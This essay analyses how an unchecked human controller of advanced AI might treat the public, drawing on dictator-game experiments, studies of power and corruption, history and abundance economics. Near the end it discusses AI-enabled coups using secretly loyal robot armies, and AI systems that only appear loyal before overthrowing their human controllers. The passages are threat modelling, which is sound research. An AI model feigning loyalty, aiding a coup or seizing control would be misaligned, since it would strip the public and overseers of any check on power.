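Enemark et al. (2016) studied Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. Because the results were so close, the winners and losers should have been much the same beforehand. The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour. Those who had held office reciprocated more, which suggests that they learned to do so in the job.

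This is less reassuring than it may sound, because reciprocity is different from generosity. Enemark et al. point out that politicians need reciprocity to bargain with each other and help constituents, but also to take bribes. Politicians have to return favours because other people can withhold theirs, but an unchecked controller would not need anyone's favours. The comparison also can't show what kind of people become politicians, since everyone in it had already run for office.

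How a leader gets the job could matter too. Drazen and Ozbay studied why elected officials seem to care more about others than appointed ones do. Voters may simply choose kinder people, so they used an experiment to separate the effect of how leaders are chosen from that of their character. The explanation they favour is again reciprocity, in which people who owe their position to voters want to repay them. Someone who had seized control of AI, or had built it in private, would not owe the public anything.

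*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct test of holding power. In its variants of the dictator game, a leader completely controlled what everyone in the group earned. The leader could take more, but every five units gained cost the followers six in total. Bendahan and colleagues define power as having more people who depend on you and more options for imposing your will on them, and they varied both. Government Executive (2014) reports that the researchers picked the leaders at random in the first experiment, so the results cannot be due to selfish people seeking the role.

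They expected power to work by making it less uncomfortable to break a social norm. In their model, a leader's satisfaction is:

U = L + l × x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

In this model, a modest loss of inhibition can turn a restrained leader into one who takes the maximum. The leader starts with some money and gains more with each step of taking. Steps beyond what the norm allows feel bad, but less so as the leader's power rises. Suppose each step brings 5 units and the norm allows two steps. If each further step feels as bad as losing 7 units, the leader stops at two. If more power reduces that feeling to 4, each further step is a net gain of 1 unit, so the leader takes as much as the rules permit.

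In the first experiment, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each independently made leaders more corrupt. In the second, with 240 participants making decisions over time, the most corrupt leaders had both a lot of power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but power still made them more corrupt. The researchers had also made leaders aware of what the participants thought a responsible leader should do.

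These results don't necessarily mean that power changed anyone's character. Leaders with more options may take more because their earlier options didn't let them take as much as they wanted, just as some robbers in Cologne said they would have taken more than half. The distinction makes little difference to the followers, but it affects how much we can learn about future controllers from their past. A careful observer might spot the dangerous ones in advance if power only reveals what people already wanted, but a good record offers less protection if power changes them. The finding about honesty suggests that power does change people.

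Mead et al. (2018) suggest that power corrupts by making people feel entitled, particularly those with high testosterone. They stress that many people do not misuse power. Screening future controllers by their hormones would be unwise, since the evidence comes from a few experiments.

### How well research on power holds up

Much of the older research that Bendahan and colleagues build on is weak. They note that psychologists have usually asked people to imagine having power, or to remember a time when they had it, and then measured choices with little or nothing at stake. They also cite a well-known 2012 study by Piff and colleagues, which reported that people of higher status behave more unethically. Schmukle and colleagues describe two later attempts to replicate parts of that study with large samples, both of which failed. Because those studies were about social class, the failed replications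 do not show that power is harmless.

Experimental results often shrink or fail to hold up when studies are repeated, which is a reason for caution about any single experiment. In their work on repeating the experiment with elected and appointed leaders, Ozbay and Snowberg cite two large projects in which 11 of 18 economics results and 35 of 97 psychology results held up. In the 26 studies that Holzmeister and colleagues repeated, the average effect was 45% as large as in the originals. The experiments by Bendahan and colleagues have the advantage of using real money and giving people real control over others' pay, and two kinds of power had similar effects. Power probably makes some people more selfish, but the effect may be smaller than the first results suggest.

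Even a solid result would apply only to people who led a few others for a short time, so it could not show whether permanent, completely secure power would improve people by removing their fear of rivals.

### One controller or a committee

When only a few people decide, the share who would give nothing matters more than the average gift. About 36% of the dictators in Engel's data gave nothing, and that is also the chance that a controller picked at random from among them would give nothing.

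A committee changes the odds. If five members vote independently, the chance that at least three of them are people who would give nothing is:

10 × 0.36³ × 0.64² + 5 × 0.36⁴ × 0.64 + 0.36⁵ ≈ 25%

The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which three or four members are selfish. A committee of five is therefore somewhat safer than one person, provided that power does not attract selfish people. If selection raised the share of selfish people from 36% to 60%, the chance of a selfish majority would be about 68%, which is worse than the 60% chance that a single controller would be selfish.

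Selection would not have to be extreme for 60% of people in power to be people who would give nothing. They would need to be about 2.7 times as likely to gain power as people who would give something. If the research on millionaires is a better guide, people who would give nothing might instead be less likely to gain power.

| People who would give nothing, compared with givers | One controller gives nothing | Majority of 5 gives nothing | Majority of 15 gives nothing |
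|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely to gain power | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Equally likely | 36% | 25% | 13% |
| 2.7 times as likely | 60% | 68% | 79% |

Adding members helps when selfish people are a minority of those who could end up in charge, and hurts when they are a majority. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. None of the studies of rich households, elite students or narrow election winners measured how much more likely selfish people are to gain power, and the traits that help people gain control of advanced AI could differ from those that help them get rich or win elections.

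The calculation also assumes that members decide independently. If a founder picked four friends or loyal deputies, they would probably have similar views, and the committee would behave more like one person.

The voting rule can matter more than the number of members. If a five-member committee shares by default and needs a unanimous vote to stop, the public is fairly safe, because at the original 36% rate of giving nothing, the chance that all five members would give nothing is only 0.6%. But if the committee keeps everything by default and needs a unanimous vote to share, one selfish member can block sharing, and the chance of having at least one is 89%.

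### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Experiments can't give anyone power over a country, but some rulers have governed one population with strong checks and another with very few. Leopold II, king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, had to work with ministers and an elected parliament in Belgium. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally controlled the Congo Free State, a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium, where the inhabitants had no vote.

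Leopold's officials and the companies he licensed forced people in the Congo to collect rubber. They took hostages to make villages meet their quotas, and soldiers killed or mutilated people who fell short. Historians disagree about how many people died, partly because nobody took a census beforehand, but many estimates run into the millions, and nothing comparable happened in Belgium.

The same man ruled both places at the same time, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison shows that a ruler who behaves tolerably under checks may do terrible things without them. Likewise, how people run a company today, with a board, courts and employees who can leave, may not show how they would behave if they controlled AI without such checks.

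But Belgium and the Congo differed in more than the checks on Leopold's power. Leopold, like many of his contemporaries, regarded Africans as inferior, so the Congolese were an out-group in a way that Belgians were not. He never visited the Congo, and he acted through agents who profited from the rubber. Forced labour also made him rich. A controller with capable AI systems would not need anyone's labour, so they would have one less motive for cruelty but also one less reason to keep people alive.

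One case also can't show how often this happens. People remember Leopold because the outcome was so bad, while rulers with similar freedom who did less harm attract less attention. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to compare many rulers before and after they gained or lost checks on their power, without choosing them by how they behaved.

Leopold faced some checks even in the Congo. Missionaries and journalists exposed the abuses, foreign governments pressured Belgium, and in 1908 the Belgian state took the colony away from him. An unchecked controller of AI would have no parliament at home that could take the AI away.

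### What the owners of AI companies have promised

Several people who own or run leading AI companies have promised to give away most of their wealth. The Giving Pledge is a public promise by very rich people to give more than half of their wealth to charity during their lifetimes or in their wills. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta signed it in 2010. Elon Musk, who owns a large part of xAI's parent company, signed in 2012, and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed in 2024. In 2015 Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan also promised to give 99% of their Facebook shares to good causes over their lifetimes. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

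These promises are weak evidence of how the same people would use unchecked power, although, if kept, they would be far more generous than what a typical player gives in a dictator game. The Giving Pledge is not legally binding and sets no timetable, so a signatory can keep everything for decades without breaking it. Like the Spanish students who pledged part of a lottery prize, signatories may never have to hand over the money they promise.

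The people making these promises also benefit from a reputation for generosity, which helps their companies attract customers, staff and investors and get permission from governments. Unlike the dictators who could blame chance for a low gift, founders make their pledges by name and with the press watching. We would learn more from what founders gave before they were famous, or what they give anonymously, but anonymous gifts are hard to count.

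Giving money away can also leave the donor in control of it. Zuckerberg and Chan set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative as a company that they run, so they still decide where the money goes. In 2021 Musk donated Tesla shares worth about $5.7 billion to the Musk Foundation. Such gifts may do a great deal of good, but recipients get only what the donor chooses to pass on. A founder could keep a promise to give away 80% of a fortune and still hold all the power over the AI systems that produced it.

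## Whether a small share of a very large surplus would be enough

If AI made the economy large enough, an unchecked controller could make everyone rich by giving away far less than the 80% that some founders have promised. This is probably the strongest reason for calm about such a person, because they would need to be only slightly kind.

### One per cent of a hundred world economies

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026, or about $15,000 per person. Suppose AI multiplies output by 100 and one person controls all of it. That person could give away as much as the whole world now produces by giving up 1% a year. Split equally, this would provide a family of four with about $60,000 a year without anybody having to work.

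Ending extreme poverty would take much less. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of direct payments when nobody can tell exactly who is poor, using household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half of the world's poor. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1% would cost about $170 billion a year. Doing the same worldwide would cost roughly 0.3% of world output, or $318 billion a year according to Stanford's business school.

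| Growth in world output | Share that equals today's whole output | Share that would end extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.3% |
| 100-fold | 1% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.0001% | 0.0000003% |

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the same two growth figures in *Open Thread 415* (2026), comparing the first to the Industrial Revolution and the second to settling the solar system. Americans redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects future generosity to reach the 0.0001% to 1% required. But the 25% is a poor guide to what an unchecked controller would give, because American voters can demand it. The 2% given to charity is a better guide, and that share would still be enough.

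A small share of private fortunes could also be enough, though they would need to grow more. The world's billionaires hold $20.1 trillion, according to City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026). One per cent of that is about $24 for each person alive. For 1% to provide everyone with $500,000, these fortunes would have to double a little over 14 times. If only American billionaires gave 1%, starting from their 2024 wealth, it would take about 16 doublings, or eight years if their wealth doubled every six months.

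At 3.1% a year, the IMF's forecast for 2026, output would take about 150 years to grow 100-fold. The argument therefore depends on AI speeding up growth enormously, and on the surplus arriving before people need it. If somebody took control when output had only doubled, 1% of it would be about $300 per person per year. Alexander accepts that workers in the first industries AI takes over could have a very bad time before the economy grows enough to help them.

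### Whether the share would be above zero

One per cent of a fortune is a lot of money, but more than a third of dictators give nothing. Some of them might still give once they were rich enough, because an extra dollar matters less to a person who already has billions. Suppose a controller's satisfaction is:

U = ln(what the controller keeps) + w × ln(what everyone else has)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time a sum doubles, and w is the weight the controller puts on other people. The controller does best by giving until everyone else together has w times as much as the controller keeps. If w is 0.01 and there are 100 world economies to divide, everyone else ends up with about one. The same person would give nothing to a stranger who already had more than 1% of what that person had, so giving nothing in a laboratory would not rule out giving generously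 later.

Fehr and Schmidt's model is much less comforting. In it, an extra dollar is always worth the same to its owner, so someone who wouldn't share $10 with a crowd wouldn't share $10 trillion either. Whether abundance would help therefore depends largely on whether the controller would run out of things to want.

A person who wants to outdo a rival, or to fill as much of space as possible with a favourite project, may never have enough, even though people tire of houses and yachts and nobody could personally enjoy a galaxy. Abundance would also make cruelty easier, since a controller who wished people harm could hurt them with a trivial share of the surplus. Slight ill will towards others could therefore matter as much as slight goodwill.

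Critics point out that poverty persists even though the world could end it cheaply. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 800 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2025, and puts the annual cost of ending it at 14% of what billionaires gained that year. That cost is about 1.6% of the $20.1 trillion that billionaires hold.

This is good evidence that people can leave a cheap problem unsolved for decades. It is weaker evidence about what a single controller would do, because no billionaire could solve the problem alone. Elon Musk's fortune, which Forbes estimates at $839 billion, would cover the cost for less than three years. Each billionaire can also leave the problem to the others or to governments. Someone who controlled 100 times today's output would have nobody else to leave it to, and could pay the full cost with 0.003% of that output.

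There are practical obstacles too. Kharas and colleagues note that extreme poverty is increasingly concentrated in a few fragile states, and that nobody has yet tested some of the risks of cash payments at national scale. Capable AI systems might remove many of these obstacles. But a billionaire can help without ending all poverty. At less than $500 per person, the figure Kharas and colleagues give for the 23 countries, $1 million would cover more than 2,000 people for a year, which is a tenth of one per cent of a $1 billion fortune. If most billionaires covered as many people as they could comfortably afford to, there would be far less poverty.

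### What people might lose, and who might be left out

The calculations so far count only what the controller gives. A controller could also take, as many dictators do in experiments that allow it, and $15,000 a year would not make up for losing a house and a $60,000 salary.

England's enclosures show how people can lose while output grows. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, Parliament let landowners fence off common land where villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel. Farming became more productive, but many villagers lost a livelihood and had to work for wages. Living standards eventually rose for most people, partly because employers needed their labour. People replaced by AI could not expect to recover this way.

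Some necessities would also stay scarce. AI can multiply computers and robots, but not farmland. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth after full automation, Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now earn around 5% of global income. They expect this share to stay low, perhaps for a long time, but to approach 100% if people eventually cover the world with solar panels and robot factories. Food and housing could then become so expensive that $15,000 would buy much less than it does now. A controller who wanted to keep people comfortable would have to leave them enough land and energy, not just send them money.

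A small share would be enough only if it also reached everyone. If the controller gave the same 1% of the enlarged economy to a favoured country of 100 million people, each of them would receive about $1.26 million a year and the other eight billion people would get nothing.

With advanced enough technology, a controller might also prefer to create new recipients, such as digital minds, that were more agreeable than the existing population. If a trillion of them shared the 1% equally with humans, each human and each new being would get about $125 a year. A human could not live on that, though it might be plenty for a digital mind that was cheap to run.

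### Rivals who give less

The discussion so far has been about a single controller. If several people controlled powerful AI systems and competed for wealth or military strength, they couldn't use whatever they gave away to build factories and weapons. Critics of the argument from abundance expect the winners to be those who care least about ordinary people.

Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, describes the economic side of this problem. If everyone reinvests everything, each investor's share of the world's resources stays the same as the total grows. The share held by people who spend some of their resources on other things gradually shrinks. The speed depends on how much they spend. Suppose two controllers start with equal capital and earn the same return, but only one of them gives any away:

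| Share of capital given away each year | Giver's capital relative to the rival's after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |

Competition would quickly ruin a controller who gave away 20% of their capital a year, but one who gave away 0.1% would hardly fall behind. A controller could also keep getting richer while giving. If capital doubled every year before gifts, a controller who gave away 1% a year would have more than 900 times the original fortune after ten years.

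A controller at war could less safely give resources away, because even a small disadvantage could mean losing everything. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warns that rising defence spending could crowd out social spending even now, when governments still need their citizens. Rivals who feared defeat might think that anything they gave away should have been spent on weapons.

Governments that taxed AI wealth to support their people would face a similar problem. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country and capital earns 5% a year, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the higher-tax country after about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes only a year. Countries could prevent this by agreeing on a common tax, but Trammell and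 Patel expect agreement to become harder, because a country that stayed out might soon outgrow all the others combined.

Optimists answer that intense competition would be brief. Rivals can't pile up weapons forever without using them, so eventually one side would win or they would reach a stable settlement. Even during that competition, 1% of a rapidly growing economy could provide more than people have ever had.

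The second part of this answer is convincing if the rivalry is mainly economic and the controllers want to give something, but the first part is much less reassuring. A generous controller could avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything until the competition ended and only then starting to give. But people who had lost their income could not wait years for food. And if the controllers who gave early lost the competition, the survivor might see no reason to start giving.

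### Gifts that can stop

An annual gift also has to continue. If the controller had a 1% chance each year of ending it for good, the gift would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. The controller might change their mind, fall under the influence of new advisers or hand power to an heir with different views. When a charity stops its payments today, people can often look for work or ask their government for help. Without wages or an independent government, an interruption could become fatal much sooner.

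Owning something seems safer than receiving an allowance. Alexander calculates that somebody with $25,000 in the stock market would have $2.5 million after 100-fold growth. But Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. A controller could solve this by giving everyone shares.

Owning shares would help people only while somebody enforced their rights as owners. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* doubts that today's property claims would survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Zvi Mowshowitz raises the same doubt in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, and argues that once people have no leverage, any redistribution to them is charity. His argument holds for an unchecked controller, who could cancel people's shares as easily as an allowance.

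Mowshowitz also thinks that a very small tax could keep everyone in great material comfort, if somebody were able and willing to enforce it. But a person could have a beautiful house and excellent medical care and still have no say in anything the controller decided. Even if the controller never threatened to withdraw these things, people would know that the controller could, and might avoid criticising the controller or helping anyone who had. The controller could also attach conditions, such as following a particular religion.

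Some oil and gas states are a partial precedent. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates provide generous benefits to their citizens, who have little say over their rulers and make up about a tenth of the residents. The rest are migrant workers, most of whom get far less. Norway also has great oil wealth and shares it widely, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still depends on voters and taxpayers. This suggests that who holds power before the wealth arrives may matter more than how much wealth there is.

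Political standing can also protect people's material comfort. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed roughly two to three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. This is partly because harvests and transport improved, but also because elected governments risked being voted out if people starved.

Trammell and Patel think people could keep a share of power after their labour lost its value. If democracy survived, redistribution might become easier, since high taxes would no longer discourage anyone from working. They also suggest that people can have power because they can cause damage, not only because production needs them, and that it should be possible to share enough of this power for ordinary people to demand a say. Mowshowitz doubts this, because AI systems could also leave humans unable to use violence effectively. A controller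 who wanted the gifts to last would have to give other people some means of enforcing them, such as control over part of the AI systems, and this would be a check on the controller.

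## How far the results carry over to controllers of AI

Most of the evidence about how people treat the powerless comes from games that last a few minutes. Using it to predict how an unchecked controller would behave assumes that the results largely hold outside the experiment (external validity). Researchers have tested this by comparing what the same people do in games and in ordinary life, and found that the two match poorly.

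### Whether the games predict what people do

In 2007, Levitt and List gave reasons to doubt that people behave the same way outside experiments as in them. In one experiment they describe, List had dealers sell sports cards in a laboratory, and buyers who offered more money got better cards. At a trade show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them, higher offers brought better cards only if buyers could check the quality and might come back. Levitt and List also cite Benz and Meier, who found that people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60% of the money they received in an experiment.

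*Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) discusses a reply by the economist Colin Camerer defending laboratory experiments. Camerer argued that experiments are mainly for testing general theories, not for forecasting behaviour in a particular place, and that results from the laboratory and the outside world often agree when researchers match the two settings closely.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez ran a more systematic test in *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), with details in an earlier version, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015). They recruited 363 people at the London School of Economics for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven games, including a dictator game with £10. Their choices were typical, with 37% of dictators giving nothing and 25% splitting the money evenly.

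After the third session, participants collected £30 in cash and left one at a time. Outside, each met an assistant who was secretly part of the experiment. The assistant asked some of them to help carry two boxes to the basement, some to lend a phone, and others to give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Of those asked, 88% carried the boxes and 70% lent the phone, but only a third gave to the environmental charity.

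People's choices in the games barely predicted what they did outside them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between the two, and only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The participants had been fairly consistent from one game to another, so they weren't choosing at random.

The experiment can't rule out a weak connection, because only 44 to 73 people faced each situation. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between people's choices in a game and what they do elsewhere. If that were the true correlation, a test with 50 people would detect it about one time in six. Choices in the game would then account for about 2% of the variation in behavior elsewhere (0.14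 squared). The true correlation may be even lower, since researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to make the dictator game a better predictor. Their participants in Barcelona played one or two of four versions of the game. Some days later, they met a woman collecting for charity in a university square, and after a few weeks they received an email about volunteering.

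| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient is another student | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Recipient is a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Charity, and the dictator earned the money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Charity, earned money, and a collector asks in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The last version of the game predicted donations very well, but by then it was nearly the same as the situation it was meant to predict. In both, a woman asked people for money for a charity soon after they had collected their pay. The changes to the game did not help predict who would be interested in volunteering. Donations in the square predicted this no better, with a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people.

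Laboratories are artificial, and even outside them, generosity in one situation is a weak predictor of generosity in another. So a record of charitable giving may be a poor guide to how somebody would use unchecked control of AI, and no researcher can build a game that resembles that situation closely enough to give a better prediction.

Experiments are more useful for finding what makes people in general more or less generous. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (2013), Al-Ubaydli and List explain that the original criticism concerned exact amounts, and that laboratories are well suited to finding the direction of an effect. List defends laboratory experiments at greater length in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026).

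*Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, by Mitchell, collected 217 comparisons between psychological effects in the laboratory and in the field. According to The Psychologist, a magazine, the two sets of effect sizes had a correlation of about 0.7, and 14% of the effects changed direction outside the laboratory. In social psychology, the branch closest to this subject, the correlation was 0.53, and effects reversed more often than in other branches of psychology.

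The finding that people give less when they can also take is more likely to hold for a controller of AI than the finding that 64% of dictators give something. Researchers have seen giving fall in this way in several countries, whereas amounts such as the 64% figure change a great deal with the setting.

### Whether the roles would be the same

The experimenter in a dictator game makes the recipient powerless, but a controller of AI would have to make the population powerless themselves, and past attempts to do this have often failed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military coup in Ghana after which the new regime handed power back because so many people were unhappy with how it governed. The regime couldn't run the country without their cooperation, but a regime with sufficiently capable AI might be able to.

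Davidson explains that a tenth of the army can be enough for a coup if everyone else believes it has already succeeded, since few soldiers want to fight on the losing side. A coup using military robots could also succeed if a tenth of them were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

AI could therefore put people in the recipient's position, but whether it does depends largely on whom military systems obey and what they do when a leader gives an illegal order. Davidson points out that current American law may not clearly forbid a robot army that simply obeys the president, because the people who wrote it never imagined one. Legislators could still change the law.

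It is harder to say whether the controller would resemble the participants, because there is little evidence on how likely selfish people are to gain power. The participants are not a random sample of the public either. Al-Ubaydli and List note that an ordinary experiment measures an effect only among people who agree to take part, and those who refuse may respond differently. The card dealers who turned down List's invitation to the laboratory treated buyers at the trade show somewhat worse than the other dealers did, although the difference was not significant.

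The evidence about people in charge of companies is more favourable. Levitt and List describe an experiment by Fehr and List in which chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy than students. But an executive loses little by being honest about a few dollars, and these executives had not tried to take control of a country.

### How a controller's situation would differ

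Even a controller with the character of an average student would face a very different choice from the one a dictator faces in a laboratory. The table shows how each difference would probably affect everyone else.

| In the laboratory | For an unchecked controller | Likely effect on other people | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money is usually a windfall | The wealth probably feels earned | Worse | Direct evidence from dictator games |
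| One decision | Decisions over many years | Unclear, perhaps worse | Argument, plus some evidence from wages |
| About ten minutes to choose | Decades to reflect | Unclear | Argument only |
| A few fixed options | Almost any option | Worse if it makes taking possible, better if it allows new ways to help | Direct evidence on taking, argument on helping |
| An experimenter sets the rules | Nobody sets the rules | Worse | Mixed evidence on being watched, argument on the rest |
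| The participant is safe | The ruler may fear rivals | Worse while the fear lasts | Argument and historical cases |

The wage evidence comes from Gneezy and List, who paid some workers more than they had promised. Levitt and List report that the better-paid workers tried harder for the first few hours, but no harder than others over the following days. If generosity fades as quickly, a single gift in a laboratory overstates how much people would give year after year. But a controller, unlike a dictator in an experiment, could give nothing in the first year and start in the second, though that would be too late for anyone who had starved in the meantime.

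More time to think could make a controller treat people better or worse. A dictator who has to decide on the spot may give money because refusing feels awkward, and a controller with years to think would have time to get over the awkwardness or find an excuse. But people also do harm in anger that they later regret, and time to think could prevent some of it.

A wider choice of options also gives people more ways to help others. Levitt and List point out that someone who gives no money may help in another way, such as by volunteering. A controller of advanced AI could fund the development of cures for diseases, which would be worth far more to most people than a share of $10.

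The experimenter's rules are easy to overlook because nobody in a laboratory tests them. Economists do not let participants take each other's homes or threaten each other, so the worst a dictator can do is send somebody home without a few dollars. We cannot learn from these experiments how many people would do something much worse if they could.

These effects could overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Someone who already takes everything because the wealth feels earned cannot take more because nobody is watching. But the two differences with the best evidence, earned wealth and the option to take, both make people less generous. Average giving in the laboratory is therefore more likely to overstate than understate what a controller would give, unless extreme wealth and security change people a great deal.

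### Whether secure power would make people kinder

Some people argue that rulers have mostly been cruel because of fear, need or ignorance, and that a controller with a loyal and honest AI would have none of these.

Rulers often had good reason to fear their rivals. A king who lost the throne could be killed along with his family, so showing a rival mercy was dangerous. Much of rulers' other cruelty came from need. Russian nobles lived off the work of their serfs and would have become much poorer by freeing them, and Leopold II wanted rubber from the Congo. If AI systems did all the work and defeated any attack, a controller would gain nothing by exploiting or terrorising people.

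Ignorance has killed enormous numbers of people. In 1958, Mao Zedong's government had people across China kill sparrows because the birds ate grain. The insects the sparrows had been eating then multiplied and damaged the crops, contributing to one of the worst famines in history. Around the same time, a Soviet regional leader promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production in a year. He did it partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals, which ruined production in the following years. A ruler with a truthful and very capable AI adviser could have learned in advance that both plans would fail.

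The optimists go further and expect the controller to become a better person over time. The controller would hear criticism without danger and could ask the AI whether the critics had a point. Few people could hold a grudge for centuries, and most would rather be admired than hated if both were equally easy. The controller would also be so wealthy that making everyone else rich would cost almost nothing.

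One proponent puts the chance of a good or very good outcome from a single secure controller at 90 to 99%, and the risk of a terrible outcome at 1 to 10%. The terrible outcomes would come mainly from people who enjoy cruelty or have almost no empathy, and who would not behave better however safe or well informed they were. The proponent calls these estimates unreliable and would prefer to slow or pause AI development.

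This argument is right that history is an imperfect guide. Every ruler has needed other people and had reason to fear some of them, so nobody knows how a ruler without those worries would behave. But the dictator game is a small test of part of the argument. Dictators in the game are safe from the recipient, and in the standard version they know exactly what their choice will do, yet more than a third give nothing. Safety and knowledge are therefore not enough to make everyone generous, so the optimistic case must depend on great wealth or long reflection, neither of which any experiment has tested. An optimist could fairly reply that being safe for ten minutes in an experiment is very different from being secure for life, especially for a student who has rent to pay.

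Critics of the argument think comfort makes people complacent. People often rethink their values because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a controller with endless entertainment might never feel the need to do so. One critic compares the controller to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for, never faces a difficulty they haven't requested, and so is unlikely to grow into a wise adult.

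The controller may not improve even with centuries to do so. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the controller sincerely asks the AI for help in becoming a better person, and that this always works. The chance that they improve within 300 years is then 95%. Now suppose there is also a 3% chance each year that the controller permanently rules out improving, perhaps by joining a cult or by ordering the AI never to question them again. The chance that they ever improve is then only about 25%, however long they live. The optimists are right only if good changes are much more likely than permanent bad ones, and they have no evidence for that.

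The controller might also not want an honest adviser. Mao had one in his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who in 1959 criticised the policies that were causing the famine. Mao dismissed him and continued the policies. So rulers had chosen or created some of the ignorance that the optimists blame for past disasters. Dictators in the experiments who choose not to know what the recipient loses do the same on a small scale.

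Critics also cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government refused to accept limits on using the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute is good evidence that governments want obedient AI, but not that they want flattering AI. A ruler might prefer an adviser that always told the truth and then followed orders. Optimists add that a controller who wanted comforting answers would have to ask for them and would remember having asked, which would make self-deception harder. That may be true for the first few days, but after twenty years of gentle answers, the controller could easily have forgotten that they were ever different.

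Even a truthful AI could lead a controller in many directions. It might correctly tell the same person that they would be happier as a Buddhist, a Christian or a follower of some new ideology written for them. With nobody able to object, the controller's views could drift far from everyone else's. Rulers surrounded by admirers have often come to think they matter more than other people, and a controller could have more admirers than any of those rulers had.

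The optimists are probably right that secure power would remove some motives for cruelty. But their estimate of 90 to 99% looks too high, because it assumes the controller will keep asking for the truth and caring about the answer. It also leaves out the struggle to gain control, when the controller would have rivals to fear and strong reasons to act ruthlessly.

If fear makes rulers worse, several rival controllers might treat people worse than a single secure one. Some optimists therefore prefer concentrated control to giving everybody AI that could design new weapons, since one malicious person might cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that defences would improve along with the weapons, and that spreading power has usually helped the people affected. The two sides disagree mostly about weapons, and economic games provide no evidence about those. Both would prefer that nobody build such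 powerful AI yet, or that it act on good values instead of simply obeying somebody.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

AI systems, rather than people, might become the unchecked rulers. In the AXRP interview, Davidson ranks coups by people using AI as perhaps the second most important risk from AI, behind a takeover by AI itself. But because so few people work on human coups, Davidson thinks extra effort would do more good there than on AI takeover. Many people want power, and AI development may give a few of them the means to take and keep it.

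A person who uses AI to seize power could later lose it to the AI. A president who stages a coup with a robot army needs the robots to be loyal. If they only seem loyal, the coup may still succeed, but the AI systems could then remove the president. Making AI reliably obedient would prevent the AI takeover but not the coup. That would be an improvement only if people would be better off under the president than under the AI.

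A human ruler would have grown up among other people and would probably care about some of them, which is a reason to expect that ruler to leave some people alive and comfortable, though not necessarily very many. Some people think a human ruler could still be worse than an AI one, because today's AI systems are mostly polite and cooperative, many language models give generously in dictator games, and the people who seize power are unlikely to be the kindest. But the models lose nothing by giving in these games, and an AI system that had overthrown its human controllers is unlikely to be a typical polite assistant.

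### How far one experiment should change someone's mind

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that an unchecked controller would take as much as possible from everyone else, and then learns that most people in the Big Robber game took as much as the rules allowed. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to work out how much this should change their estimate. The rule multiplies the odds that the belief is true by how many times as likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

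The first calculation assumes that the laboratory is fully relevant to controllers. The chance that most robbers in an experiment would take all they can might then be 80% if controllers would do the same, and 20% if controllers would hold back. Because the result is four times as likely if controllers would take all they can, observing it raises the odds that they would from even to 4 to 1, or from 50% to 80%.

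If the laboratory is completely irrelevant, the result is equally likely either way (say 50%), and the person should not change their mind. Between these extremes, let r be the probability that the laboratory is relevant:

chance of the result if controllers would take all they can = 0.8r + 0.5(1 − r)

chance of the result if controllers would hold back = 0.2r + 0.5(1 − r)

For somebody who starts at 50%, the updated probability is 0.5 + 0.3r. The table also shows results for people who start with a firmer opinion.

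| Starting belief that a controller would take all they can | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 88% | 94% |

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the laboratory result is relevant should move only from 50% to 56%. With so small a chance of relevance, people who disagreed before the experiment will still disagree afterwards, because their starting beliefs matter much more than the result.

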